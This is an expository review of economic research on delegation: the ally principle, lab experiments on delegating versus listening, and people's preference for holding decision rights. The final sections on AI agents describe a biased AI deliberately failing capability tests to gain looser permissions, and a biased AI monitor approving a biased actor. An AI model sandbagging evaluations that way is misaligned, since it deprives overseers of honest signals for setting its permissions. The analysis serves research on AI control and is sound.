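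The other party may also be the principal's successor. Feinstein and Nou argue that political appointees give authority to like-minded civil servants to keep it away from the next administration. On their ideological scale, secretaries of agriculture are at about −1 under Democratic presidents and +1 under Republican ones, while the average for career staff across all agencies is −0.25. With squared losses, a Democratic secretary would rather delegate a decision to staff at −0.25 if there is more than a 14% chance that a Republican would otherwise make it.

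The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the ally principle. Transfers were more common in the last three months of a presidency, but the result was statistically significant in only 10 of 18 versions of the analysis. Transfers were less common just after a president won re-election, as expected if appointees were worried about their successors. Agencies also rarely took authority back, with about one published revocation for every 140 new transfers.

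### Which exceptions survive in a common model

These exceptions come from models that differ in many ways. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) varied the standard assumptions within a common framework, in which a policy and a random shock determine the outcome. According to Jo's summary, the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferences, but it can fail when some agents are more capable than others or when agents are imperfectly informed.

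The second failure can occur even if all agents are equally well informed. Suppose losses are proportional to distance instead of squared, and every agent faces a 40% chance that the outcome will be 0.5 higher than it intended. Each agent does best by aiming at its own favourite outcome. An agent who wants 0.1 more than the principal gives the principal an average loss of 0.30, while one who wants 0.2 less gives a loss of 0.24. The second agent's preferences are further from the principal's, but its downward bias partly offsets the upward error. An agent with no bias is still best, with a loss of 0.20.

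Bendor and Meirowitz also find that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on the principal being risk-averse. In the numerical example, full delegation beats deciding without information at any bias below 0.289 with squared losses, and still does at any bias below 0.25 when losses are proportional to distance. Many more results depend on the assumption that the uncertainty is the same for every policy. Under this assumption, an expert who knows the shock can choose a policy that produces exactly the outcome it wants. The assumption is less plausible if the expert has learned from running one programme and knows little about how a replacement would work.

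### Delegating to an AI whose values are uncertain

In most of these models, the principal knows what each candidate wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should let an AI system decide if they don't know exactly what it values or believes. They also consider the system's *reach*, the decisions and options it has access to.

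They first ask what it would take for the person to prefer the AI's choice in every possible decision. If the two have the same values, the person must trust the AI's beliefs completely. This means that if the person learns that the AI expects any quantity to be at least any number t, the person must expect this too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved this result in 2021.

Herrmann and colleagues show that if the person and the AI may have different values, the person must also come to agree with the AI's preferences. For any two options, if the person strictly prefers one after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must have the same preference.

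The car owner and the mechanic show why this is so demanding. Suppose two repair plans are identical unless the car needs exactly half a day's work, in which case the first provides half a day and the second slightly more. The owner can choose the first plan without knowing anything about the car. A mechanic who finds that the car needs half a day, and who has even a small bias towards more work, will choose the second. His knowledge doesn't help the owner make this choice, so any disagreement makes him a worse person to decide. The theorem assumes that the possible decisions include choices like this one.

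The condition does not depend on how much the person would lose. A mechanic with a bias of 0.001 would still fail it, even though the owner might lose only a millionth on the choice between the two plans. An AI that fails the test may therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous.

For a particular kind of task, the person can instead compare average results. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She gets 2.00 on average by always opening it. Bob knows one amount that the box doesn't contain, but he is equally likely to value opening it 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. Because his values differ, letting him decide lowers it to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

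In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses money on average, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob again knows one amount that it doesn't contain, but he weighs each gain or loss by its square root, so losing $400 is only four times as bad for him as gaining $25 is good. If he leaves the box shut when indifferent, he earns her about $23 on average. An expert with her own values would earn her $29, but Bob is still better than nobody. (Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating even if Alice has to pay him $50, but that fee is more than he earns her.)

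The options open to a delegate can matter more than its values or information. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes, gets one at random, and earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also has access to two better boxes, and with all five equally likely he averages 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 for himself each time. An AI with more options could also do more damage, because some of those options may be far worse than any the person could have chosen.

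These comparisons require the person to estimate which decisions will come up and how the AI will behave in them. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the AI has consistent preferences, which they acknowledge is rarely true of real systems. If the stakes are low and the task comes up often, the person can try delegating and learn from the results. Trial and error is much less useful for a single high-stakes decision, because the first mistake may already do serious harm.

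## Experiments on delegating and listening

To decide whether to delegate, a principal has to predict what the agent would do with the decision and what the agent would say if the principal kept it. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof studied this problem with 466 people in Amsterdam, who repeatedly played a game for money in which the agent always knew the state. Half played managers (the principals) and half workers (the agents).

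In each round, a manager and a worker ended up with one of three projects. The table shows the points each project earned them, with the manager's first.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In the first three states, which were equally likely, the manager and the worker wanted the same project. In the conflict state, the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. Only the worker saw the state. The probability of conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the group.

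### What the manager should do

A manager who delegates can forbid some of the projects. Forbidding C protects her in the conflict state, where the worker then chooses B instead, but they both earn 90 fewer points in state 3. Her average points are as follows.

| Permitted projects | Conflict 25% | Conflict 40% | Conflict 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 72.5 | 60 | 43 |
| A and B | 67.5 | 70 | 73 |
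| A only | 50 | 64 | 83 |

She should therefore permit everything at 25%, forbid C at 40%, and insist on A at 60%.

Dessein's case for delegating assumes a known bias, but this manager doesn't know whether there is any conflict, so it doesn't settle whether she should listen instead. If she listens, a worker in the conflict state will ask for C, as if the state were 3. At 25%, the conflict state and state 3 are equally likely, so after a request for C she would refuse, because C would earn her 55 points on average and A would earn her 60. Workers can then convey at most whether the state is 1, and she averages 67.5, the same as if she had permitted only A and B. Full delegation earns her 5 points more on average because it commits her to accepting C. At 40% and 60%, she averages the same by listening as by delegating with the best permitted set.

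All this assumes that neither side randomises. Suppose the manager grants a request for C only 7 times in 11 and otherwise picks A. In the conflict state, asking for C now earns the worker 80 points on average, the same as the compromise, B, so he is willing to ask for B some of the time. At a 40% chance of conflict, he asks for B in 55% of conflict rounds and for C in the rest. This makes the manager indifferent between A and C when he asks for C, so she is willing to randomise too. She averages 75.3 points in this equilibrium, and 74.1 when the chance of conflict is 25%. Both averages are higher than she can get by letting the worker choose from any set of permitted projects, because he would take his favourite. The equilibrium doesn't exist when the chance of conflict is 60%.

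The participants could not commit to a lottery, but a manager who could would do better still. She could permit A, B, and a gamble that gives C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. If the worker takes B whenever he is indifferent, she averages 80.7 points when the chance of conflict is 40%.

### What managers and workers did

Everyone played 20 rounds in which the manager had to listen and 20 in which she had to delegate. In the next 20 rounds, she chose between the two. The computer kept re-pairing people at random, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

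When they had to delegate, managers permitted 2.6 projects on average at a 25% chance of conflict, 1.9 at 40% and 1.7 at 60%. The best numbers were 3, 2 and 1, so managers adjusted in the right direction but permitted too many projects at 60%, where they allowed all three 13% of the time.

Workers mostly used their discretion to benefit themselves. When all three projects were available in the conflict state, they chose C about 75% to 87% of the time and otherwise chose the compromise. They seldom punished managers for restricting them. If the manager had forbidden C and the state was 3, a worker could punish her by choosing A, which lowered each of their payoffs by 10 points. Workers did so in only 3% to 10% of cases, far less often than one might expect from the experiments on the hidden costs of control.

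When managers had to listen, workers told the truth at least 92% of the time in each of the first three states. In the conflict state, they admitted the conflict or said nothing in only 2%, 7% and 12% of cases as conflict became more likely. Otherwise, they nearly always claimed to be in state 2 or 3.

Managers almost always granted a request for A. They granted a request for C, or believed a claim that the state was 3, less often as conflict became more likely, with the rate falling from 50% to 35% to 23%. When the chance of conflict was 25%, they were too suspicious, because C was always the best answer given how workers actually behaved. When it was 60%, they were too trusting of requests for B, which they granted 61% of the time even though A was more often the better choice.

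### Why talk did better than the simple theory

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof measured how closely workers' messages tracked the state on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.74, 0.70 and 0.67 for the three chances of conflict. If no one randomises, the theory predicts 0.56 at the two lower chances and zero at the highest.

The equilibrium with randomising accounts for much of this when the chance of conflict is 25% or 40%. It predicts scores of 0.78 and 0.70, respectively. Workers in the conflict state did switch between asking for B and asking for C, but not in the predicted proportions. At a 25% chance of conflict, the equilibrium predicts that they would ask for C in 91% of conflict rounds, but they did so in 54%.

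It can't explain the honest messages at 60%, so something else must have caused them. One possible cause is a small number of gullible managers. If most managers ignore all messages and always choose A, a worker in state 2 or 3 earns nothing from them, so he may as well tell the truth in case his manager is one of the few who will believe him. Once workers are honest in those states, their messages carry information, and sceptical managers have a reason to listen. A few gullible managers can therefore change how everyone else behaves, even if no worker is honest in the conflict state.

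There is little direct evidence that workers' dislike of lying and managers' gullibility explain the results. In a separate game at the end, workers reported a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for higher reports. About a third of them always told the truth, and nearly half the managers believed every report. Yet a worker's honesty in that game was barely correlated with honesty in the conflict state (0.10), and a manager's trust was barely correlated with whether she followed messages (0.11). The explanation also came late. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016), an earlier paper on the first part of the data, concluded that neither dislike of lying nor gullibility seemed to drive the results.

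The wording of messages made some difference to how often workers told the truth. At a 40% chance of conflict, workers who could only make statements about the state were truthful in 16% of conflict rounds, compared with under 3% for workers who could only recommend a project. One possible reason is that recommending C when it is bad for the manager does not feel like a lie.

### Which arrangement paid better

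A manager doesn't necessarily earn more when messages are more informative, since she may respond to them badly. The next table shows how many more points per round managers earned than they would have by always choosing A.

| | Conflict 25% | Conflict 40% | Conflict 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening, predicted without randomising | 17.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Listening, predicted with randomising | 24.1 | 11.3 | no such equilibrium |
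| Listening, observed | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Delegating, predicted | 22.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Delegating, observed | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |

Listening came close to its best predicted result at 25% and 40%. Delegating fell well short at 40%, where more than a third of managers' permitted sets contained either one project or all three. At 60%, managers would have done better to ignore the workers. The gap between listening and delegating was statistically significant only at 40%.

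When managers could choose, they kept the decision in 63% of cases at a 25% chance of conflict, 65% at 40% and 71% at 60%. This trend was not statistically significant, and the theory predicted no particular one. It is still odd that managers were hardly keener to listen at 40%, where listening had a clear advantage, than at 25%, where it had almost none. They did learn from their own results, since those who had earned more by delegating earlier were more likely to delegate later. (Some people may simply like holding the decision, but managers' answers to questions about control and authority did not predict their choices.)

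Managers delegated much less often when they could not restrict delegation. In some groups, managers could choose only between listening and full delegation in the last ten rounds. The share who delegated fell from 35% to 15% when the chance of conflict was 40%, and from 29% to 6% when it was 60%. An experiment that offers full delegation but no restricted form can therefore make people look more attached to control than they are.

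These comparisons come from two waves of data. The first, with 230 people in the summer of 2014, covered conflict probabilities of 25% and 40%. The second, with another 236 people, covered 40% and 60% and changed which messages workers could send. Any comparison between 25% and 60% therefore also compares the two waves. Most of the patterns hold within each wave, but the fall from 1.9 to 1.7 permitted projects is not statistically significant in the second wave alone. At 40%, which both waves covered, managers followed messages more closely in the first wave.

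### Reluctance to delegate

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, let principals choose only between full delegation and listening. In one of their two games, the agent's favourite action was always the principal's worst, but the two agreed about everything else. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told them the truth. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that a principal who could have forbidden that action would have done equally well by delegating.

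The other game removed the harmful action and gave the agent a reason to report the same state every time. In theory, the agent's reports should then have carried no information, and principals should have delegated. Most of the time they did, but a substantial minority kept the decision. Lai and Lim explain this with a model in which people think only a few steps ahead. A principal who expects the agent not to be fully strategic will expect to hear something useful, and some agents did pass on information. Keeping the decision was therefore more reasonable than the standard theory implies.

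In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) had two committee members with known biases advise a legislature. Under one rule the legislature could choose any policy, and under the other it had to choose between one member's proposal and the status quo. The members' information improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases.

### Senders who can bind themselves

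If anyone made a commitment in these experiments, it was the principal. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) instead tested commitment by the sender, with 384 New York undergraduates playing a game much like the prosecutor's. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

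The sender first announced a rule for how its message would depend on the ball's colour. It then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. The announced rule determined the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise the changed rule did. Both players knew this probability. Like the prosecutor, a fully committed sender should report red for every red ball and for some of the blue ones, in this case half.

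Some senders could lie, while others could only withhold the colour. A sender who can't lie or commit has to reveal everything, because the receiver takes silence to mean blue. With commitment, the sender can stay silent about some red balls too, so silence no longer reveals that the ball is blue. More commitment should therefore make senders who can lie more informative and those who can only withhold less informative, until both convey the same amount. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would make.

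| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction but were smaller than predicted. Commitment raised the liars' informativeness by about two thirds of the predicted increase and lowered the withholders' by about a quarter of the predicted decrease.

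Senders also secretly changed their rules much as the theory predicts. Among those who could lie and whose announced rule applied 80% of the time, the announced rules scored 0.43 and the changed ones 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they responded strongly to the announced rule when it was fully binding and hardly at all when it applied only 20% of the time.

The shortfall came largely from senders whom Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blind. Roughly 30% of the strategies at the 80% level fit this description. These senders announced the same rule they would have used without commitment. They always reported red when they could lie, which told the receiver nothing, and revealed the colour when they could only withhold it. Dislike of lying can't explain both patterns, because it would have made the senders who could lie more informative. We can't tell from the experiment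 whether these senders misunderstood what commitment could do for them or misjudged the receivers.

Receivers in this game did much better when senders could not lie, even under full commitment, where in theory the ability to lie should make no difference. Sender commitment depends on the sender understanding how to use it. A permitted set is easier to use because the agent only has to pick its favourite option from a list, which the Amsterdam workers usually did.

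### Small stakes and student participants

In Amsterdam, 100 points were worth 40 cents. In the conflict state, a worker who took C instead of B gained 16 cents and cost the manager 28 cents. With more at stake, workers might lie more readily because they would gain more, or less readily because they would do more harm. Neither the Amsterdam nor the New York experiment varied the stakes. At a 25% chance of conflict, the difference between listening and delegating was worth less than one cent a round, so a manager could follow a slight preference for either at almost no cost.

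Undergraduates who play a game for two hours may also be poor stand-ins for managers or officials with years of practice. Experience might eliminate commitment blindness, and the 25 rounds in New York were probably too few to show it. People at work also deal with the same colleagues repeatedly, which gives them a reason to admit a conflict they would hide from a stranger.

The computer enforced the commitments in both experiments. A manager who had permitted C could not withdraw it if she later suspected a conflict, and a sender could depart from its announced rule only as often as the game allowed. The managers' results therefore show how people choose a permitted set when they have to honour it, but not how many would honour it if they could overrule the worker.

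## The value people place on holding the decision

In the theory so far, a decision right is valuable only for the outcomes it brings. People may also value holding a decision for its own sake, which would make them delegate less than would be optimal under the theory. This preference is hard to measure because someone who keeps a decision may instead expect little of the agent, dislike risk, or resent how much the agent would earn. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to rule out all three explanations at once.

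### A premium measured in two steps

In one of the games, a project has two versions, and both pay the principal and the agent 100 points each if the project fails. If it succeeds, one version pays the principal 220 and the agent 190, and the other pays them the reverse. Whoever holds the decision picks the version and the probability of success, and alone pays for that probability. A 60% chance costs 36 points, for example, and a 40% chance costs 16.

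The principal names the lowest probability of success at which she would hand over the decision. The agent privately chooses the probability of success he would pursue if he got the decision, and he gets it only if his choice is at least her minimum. He doesn't know her minimum, so it can't influence his choice, and she does best to state it honestly. If she didn't, she might have to delegate when she would rather not, because her stated minimum was too low, or miss a delegation she would have liked, because it was too high. At her true minimum, she finds keeping the decision and delegating it equally good, whatever she expects the agent to do.

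Suppose a principal would choose a 60% chance herself and also demands at least 60% from the agent. If she cared only about her average points, she would accept 40%. Her choices imply two lotteries over her own points.

| | Success (60%) | Failure (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the decision | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| She delegates at her minimum | 190 | 100 | 154 |

In the second part of the experiment, she sees these two lotteries again in a shuffled set of 20, two from each of ten games. Nobody tells her where they came from, and neither now involves a decision right. For each lottery, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. If she asks for 130 points for the first and 148 for the second, she was giving up 18 points to hold the decision. Her feelings about risk and about the other person's earnings affect both parts in the same way, so they can't explain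 the 18-point difference.

On average, principals did value the delegation lottery more highly. The premium was larger when payoffs were doubled, which suggests that people don't attach a fixed price to being in charge. It was also larger when the two parties' interests were closer. This is surprising because Bartling and colleagues had expected that conflict might make a decision right valuable. Participants earned about $80 on average, so the result doesn't depend on stakes of a few cents, as the Amsterdam results might.

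Such a premium could lead the principal to delegate to a more biased agent and only consult a less biased one. In the numerical example, suppose that holding the decision is worth 0.015 to the principal, in the same units as its loss, and that it can only listen or delegate fully. At a bias of 0.1, delegating lowers the loss by 0.021, so the principal still delegates. At a bias of 0.01, communication already works so well that delegating would lower the loss by only 0.003, so the principal keeps the decision.

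### What people give up to stay in charge

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model with 35 face-down cards as the projects. One card was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the rest were worth nothing. Each party chose a probability of learning what all the cards were, at a cost that rose steeply with that probability. The party without the right to decide could then recommend a card to the decision-maker, who could choose a card or take a safe option worth 10 points to each.

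The principal and the agent each earned 40 points from their own favourite option. In two versions of the game, the principal earned 35 points from the agent's favourite. These versions differed in what the agent earned from the principal's favourite. In both, the principal lost little by letting the agent choose and gained from his extra effort, so she should always have delegated.

| Agent's points from the principal's favourite | 35 | 20 |
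|---|---|---|
| How often principals delegated | 35.5% | 42.7% |
| Principal's average points when she kept the decision | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| Principal's average points when she delegated | 24.9 | 26.6 |

Principals often kept control even when they expected agents to work hard enough that delegating would earn them more. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agent would work under each arrangement, then used the answers to calculate their expected earnings from delegating. Delegating had the higher expected payoff in 68% of the decisions to keep control in the first version and 92% in the second. Inexperience explains only part of this reluctance. In a 50-round session with a stronger incentive to delegate, the delegation rate levelled off after about 25 rounds and averaged 56.5% from then on.

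Holding the decision also changed how hard people worked. Given what they expected of the other party, decision-makers chose a probability of learning the cards that was 2 to 19 percentage points too high on average, depending on their role and the version of the game. People without the decision made no effort in 29% to 54% of cases, again depending on role and version, although a 5% chance of learning the cards cost only 0.06 points and was worth about 0.75 points if the decision-maker had an even chance of being uninformed. Aghion and Tirole were therefore right that handing over a decision motivates the person who receives it, but some people who lose it make less effort than their model predicts.

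In these games, the agent wants something different from the principal. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) found reluctance to delegate even without a conflict of interest. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. A correct answer paid $20 in either case. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although their own estimates of each person's chances implied that they should do so 56.4% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

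### Overconfidence, regret and being overruled

People who overrate their own ability will also bet on themselves too often. To separate overconfidence from a wish for control, Owens and colleagues had participants preview each question for 15 seconds and estimate their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly, before they knew they would choose between bets. When choosing, they saw only their own estimates. A participant who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%, and still bet on herself, chose the bet she had rated less likely to succeed.

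In an earlier version of the same paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) attributed about two thirds of the excess bets on oneself to overconfidence and one third to the control premium. Giving participants more information about their partner made little difference, so uncertainty about the partner probably wasn't the main reason. However, the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

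Fehr and colleagues give more weight to regret. A principal who delegates and then learns which card is her favourite may have to watch the agent choose another one. She knows she could have had her favourite if she had kept the decision, because principals worked harder when they kept it, so she would still have learned which card it was. She can avoid this regret by keeping the decision, or by delegating and making no effort to learn the cards. This would explain both the reluctance to delegate and why many people made no effort after losing control.

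Principals whose agent had overruled them were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had remained ignorant while an informed agent chose, even though the agent's favourite card paid the same in both cases. In another version, a principal who delegated could neither investigate nor make a recommendation, so the agent had nothing to overrule. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that version, compared with 41.3% in a similar game where the agent could overrule them, even though delegating paid better when the agent could overrule them.

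The evidence for regret itself is less direct. Participants who turned down more small gambles also delegated less. Fehr and colleagues take this as a sign of regret aversion, but people also turn down gambles for other reasons. Regret over wasted investigation can't explain the premium that Bartling and colleagues found, because in their game only the party holding the decision makes any effort.

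### Independence or power

Holding a decision gives a person a choice, keeps others from determining the result, and often lets them affect what someone else gets. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, call these freedom, protection from interference, and power. In an experiment in Cologne with 244 participants, they auctioned a decision right and varied what the winner received.

Suppose the right to decide guarantees a player 85 points, while without it the player has an even chance of 85 or 15, depending on what suits the other player. A player who cares only about average points should bid up to 35 for the right. In some rounds the winner's choice also affected the other player's earnings, so the right also gave the winner power over the other player. In one version, the winner got the high payoff automatically and had nothing to choose, so the right gave protection but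 no freedom.

After adjusting for attitudes to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated the average premium at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. In this example, that would raise the bid from 35 to 49. Adding power made no significant difference to bids. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the version and the assumptions behind the estimate.

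They connect this to earlier work by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, who found that people demand better odds to trust another person than to trust a randomising device. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed this to fear of betrayal. The cause could equally be a dislike of having someone else's wishes determine one's outcome.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reached a different conclusion from experiments in France and Japan. They compared the desires for power, self-reliance and independence from others, and only self-reliance was significant in either country. The two studies disagree about whether people mainly want to keep others out or to do things themselves. Neri and Rommeswinkel's version without a choice favours the first explanation. The second explains the quiz more easily, because the partner was only answering questions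 and didn't know that anyone's earnings depended on the answers.

Neither study found much taste for power, but *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) did, using a different measure. A participant could accept $12.30 each for herself and a partner, or pay up to $2 to set the partner's earnings anywhere from zero to $16.30. Suppose she pays $1 and gives the partner $9. She later chooses between two fixed outcomes, $11.30 for herself and $9 for the partner, or $12.30 each. If she paid because she wanted the partner to have $9, she should choose the first outcome. If she takes $12.30 each, she must have paid for the power to set the partner's earnings.

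About 28% of participants followed this second pattern and were willing to give up more than 10% of their potential earnings. The amounts they gave their partners covered almost the whole range, so they weren't consistently kind or cruel. The pattern nearly disappeared when the recipient was a charity, and also when paying only made a computer choose the partner's earnings at random. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that the other two studies missed this motive because their participants could affect other people's payoffs only with some probability.

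In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) removed the participant's own earnings from the decision. They found two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant liked equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Of the 1,514 people in six countries for whom they could find such a pair, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing.

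People who would pay more for the right to choose tended to care less about equality and to view authoritarian government more favourably. A principal who gives a post to whoever wants it most may therefore also select for particular aims.

### Avoiding the decision

Some people, like those 18.8%, prefer not to decide, and one reason is to avoid blame. Owens and colleagues cite experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, and by Bartling and Fischbacher, on how people use intermediaries to shift the blame for a harmful decision. Principals in Fehr and colleagues' game had no such motive, because nobody could punish them for their choice. A manager might insist on choosing her department's projects but hire a consultant to decide whom to dismiss.

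Other people's blame can't explain why 18.8% wanted to avoid the choice, because they made their choices in private and liked both divisions equally. They may dislike feeling responsible for what strangers receive. On average, they would give up 4.7% of their endowment to avoid the choice, while those who wanted to make it would give up 8.2% to do so.

People may have less reason to fear interference when the delegate is an algorithm that only makes predictions and has no wishes of its own, but they can still be reluctant to use it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly change the result. This suggests that people want to be partly the author of an outcome, which is closer to self-reliance than to a dislike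 of interference.

Letting people make such changes may do very little harm. Suppose an algorithm in the numerical example knows the state and has no bias. A person who refuses to use it and decides without information loses 0.083 on average. If the person will use it only when allowed to move its chosen action by up to 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0025, even if every change is for the worse.

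## Permitted sets for AI agents whose aims are unknown

The best cap in the numerical example depends on the agent's bias. But people who let an AI system run code or place trades seldom know exactly what it will aim for, because its aims emerge from training rather than being specified directly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what these people should permit the system to do. They keep the numerical example, with the AI as the agent and a principal who can only guess at its bias.

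### One cap for every possible bias

Suppose the AI is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4. Under full discretion, the principal loses nothing if the bias is 0 and 0.16 if it is 0.4, or 0.080 on average. If the principal knew the bias, it would give an unbiased AI full discretion and cap a biased AI's action at 0.6, for an average loss of 0.037.

Without that knowledge, it has to use the same cap, c, in both cases. With a known bias, the best cap was the one at which b² − (1 − c)² equals zero. Now the principal sets the average of this expression to zero, which gives

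c = 1 − √(average of b²).

Here the average of b² is 0.08, so the cap is about 0.72 and the loss is 0.044. The single cap achieves about 85% of what the principal could gain by knowing the bias. The formula holds if the cap is at least as high as the largest possible bias.

Asking the AI what its bias is doesn't help the principal. If the principal promises a cap of 1 to an AI that reports no bias and a cap of 0.6 to one that reports 0.4, a biased AI will claim to have no bias, and the loss will be 0.059, which is worse than with the single cap. More complicated menus, including sets with gaps, don't help either. Bergemann and colleagues prove this by replacing each set on a menu with a cap that the AI choosing it would like equally well, and showing that this never hurts the principal. Because the AI picks the set it prefers, these caps can only rise with its bias, whereas the principal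 wants them to fall as bias rises. Some single cap therefore lies between the matched cap and the principal's ideal one for every possible bias, and it does at least as well as the menu.

The cap also affects which AI the principal would want to train. Suppose one training method always produces a bias of 0.4, while another produces 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. Under full discretion, the predictable method has the lower loss, 0.160 compared with 0.170. With the best cap for each, the unpredictable method is slightly better, at 0.073 compared with 0.075. The cap limits the damage from a bias of 0.5, and an AI with a bias of 0.3 uses its remaining discretion well.

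Bergemann and colleagues call a smaller spread of possible biases "interpretability", so in their terms more interpretability can hurt. The word is a little misleading here, because finding out the actual bias of an AI produced by the unpredictable method would reduce the principal's loss from 0.073 to 0.069. A narrower spread also helps when the average bias is small. The loss is 0.029 when the bias is certain to be 0.2, compared with 0.044 when it could be either 0 or 0.4.

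### Permissions that depend on a test

An AI can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its abilities. The principal can therefore learn something from a test that it couldn't learn by questioning the AI, provided that ability is related to bias in the right way.

Suppose again that the bias is 0 or 0.4, and that the biased AI can't take any action above 0.9, while the unbiased one can take any action. The principal tests whether the AI can take an action of 1, then sets a cap of 1 if it passes and 0.6 if it fails. The biased AI would prefer the higher cap but can't pass, and the unbiased AI has no reason to fail, so the principal does as well as if it had known the bias.

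Suppose the biased AI is the more capable one. The principal would like to cap it at 0.6 and let the unbiased AI go up to its limit of 0.9. But if failing the test leads to a looser cap, the biased AI will fail it deliberately, and the loss will be 0.051. The principal does better by ignoring the test and setting a single cap of 0.72.

| | Single cap | Best use of the test | Bias known |
|---|---|---|---|
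| The abler AI is unbiased | 0.0436 | 0.0373 | 0.0373 |
| The abler AI is biased | 0.0436 | 0.0436 | 0.0375 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of abilities, when the principal can choose only caps. Testing is as good as knowing the bias if bias falls as ability rises, but it doesn't help if bias rises with ability. If bias is highest at middle levels of ability, the best rule gives a range of AIs the same cap and sets higher caps for those that tests show to be very able.

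They apply the model to the policies under which AI companies decide how to deploy a system after evaluating what it can do. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, requires stricter demonstrations of safety for more capable models. In the model, tightening an AI's permissions as its score rises gives it a reason to score badly. (A company can also respond to a high score by improving its own security, which doesn't necessarily restrict the AI.)

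The principal has to know how ability and bias are related. If it gives the looser cap to an AI that passes, but the more able AI is the biased one, the principal's loss is 0.069, nearly as bad as under full discretion.

### A monitor with a bias of its own

The principal could also ask a second AI to watch the first. In another model from *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a weak *monitor* can see the bias of a strong *actor* but doesn't know the state. The monitor also has a bias, which is known, and the principal decides how much power to give it. For example, the monitor's bias might be 0.1 and the actor's either 0 or 0.3.

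If the monitor can only approve or reject the actor, rejection sets the action to 0.5 whatever the state. The monitor loses 0.04 by approving an actor with a bias of 0.3, because their biases differ by 0.2, and would lose 0.093 by rejecting it. It therefore approves every actor, and the principal does no better than without a monitor.

If the monitor can set permissions, it caps the biased actor at 0.9, although the principal would prefer a cap of 0.7. It also forbids the unbiased actor from taking actions below 0.2, because it considers that actor's actions too low. The principal loses 0.063 with the biased actor and 0.003 with the unbiased one.

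If the monitor can set rewards, it subtracts 0.4 per unit of action from the biased actor's reward and adds 0.2 per unit to the unbiased actor's. Both then choose an action equal to the state plus 0.1, which is exactly what the monitor wants, and the principal loses 0.010. The model includes no cost for these rewards, which would be unrealistic for a human agent's pay but is more plausible for rewards in training.

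| Chance that the actor is biased | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor approves or rejects | 0.0045 | 0.0090 | 0.0180 |
| Monitor sets permissions | 0.0057 | 0.0087 | 0.0148 |
| Monitor sets rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| No monitor, principal sets the best cap | 0.0034 | 0.0066 | 0.0128 |

Among the three kinds of monitor, approval is best when the chance of a biased actor is below about 9%, permissions are best from there to about 12%, and rewards are best above that. A monitor with more power corrects the actor more precisely, but towards the monitor's own aims, so the added power is worthwhile only if the actor is likely enough to be worse. The ranking also depends on the monitor's bias. If the chance of a biased actor is 5%, rewards are best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, and approval is best when it is above about 0.08.

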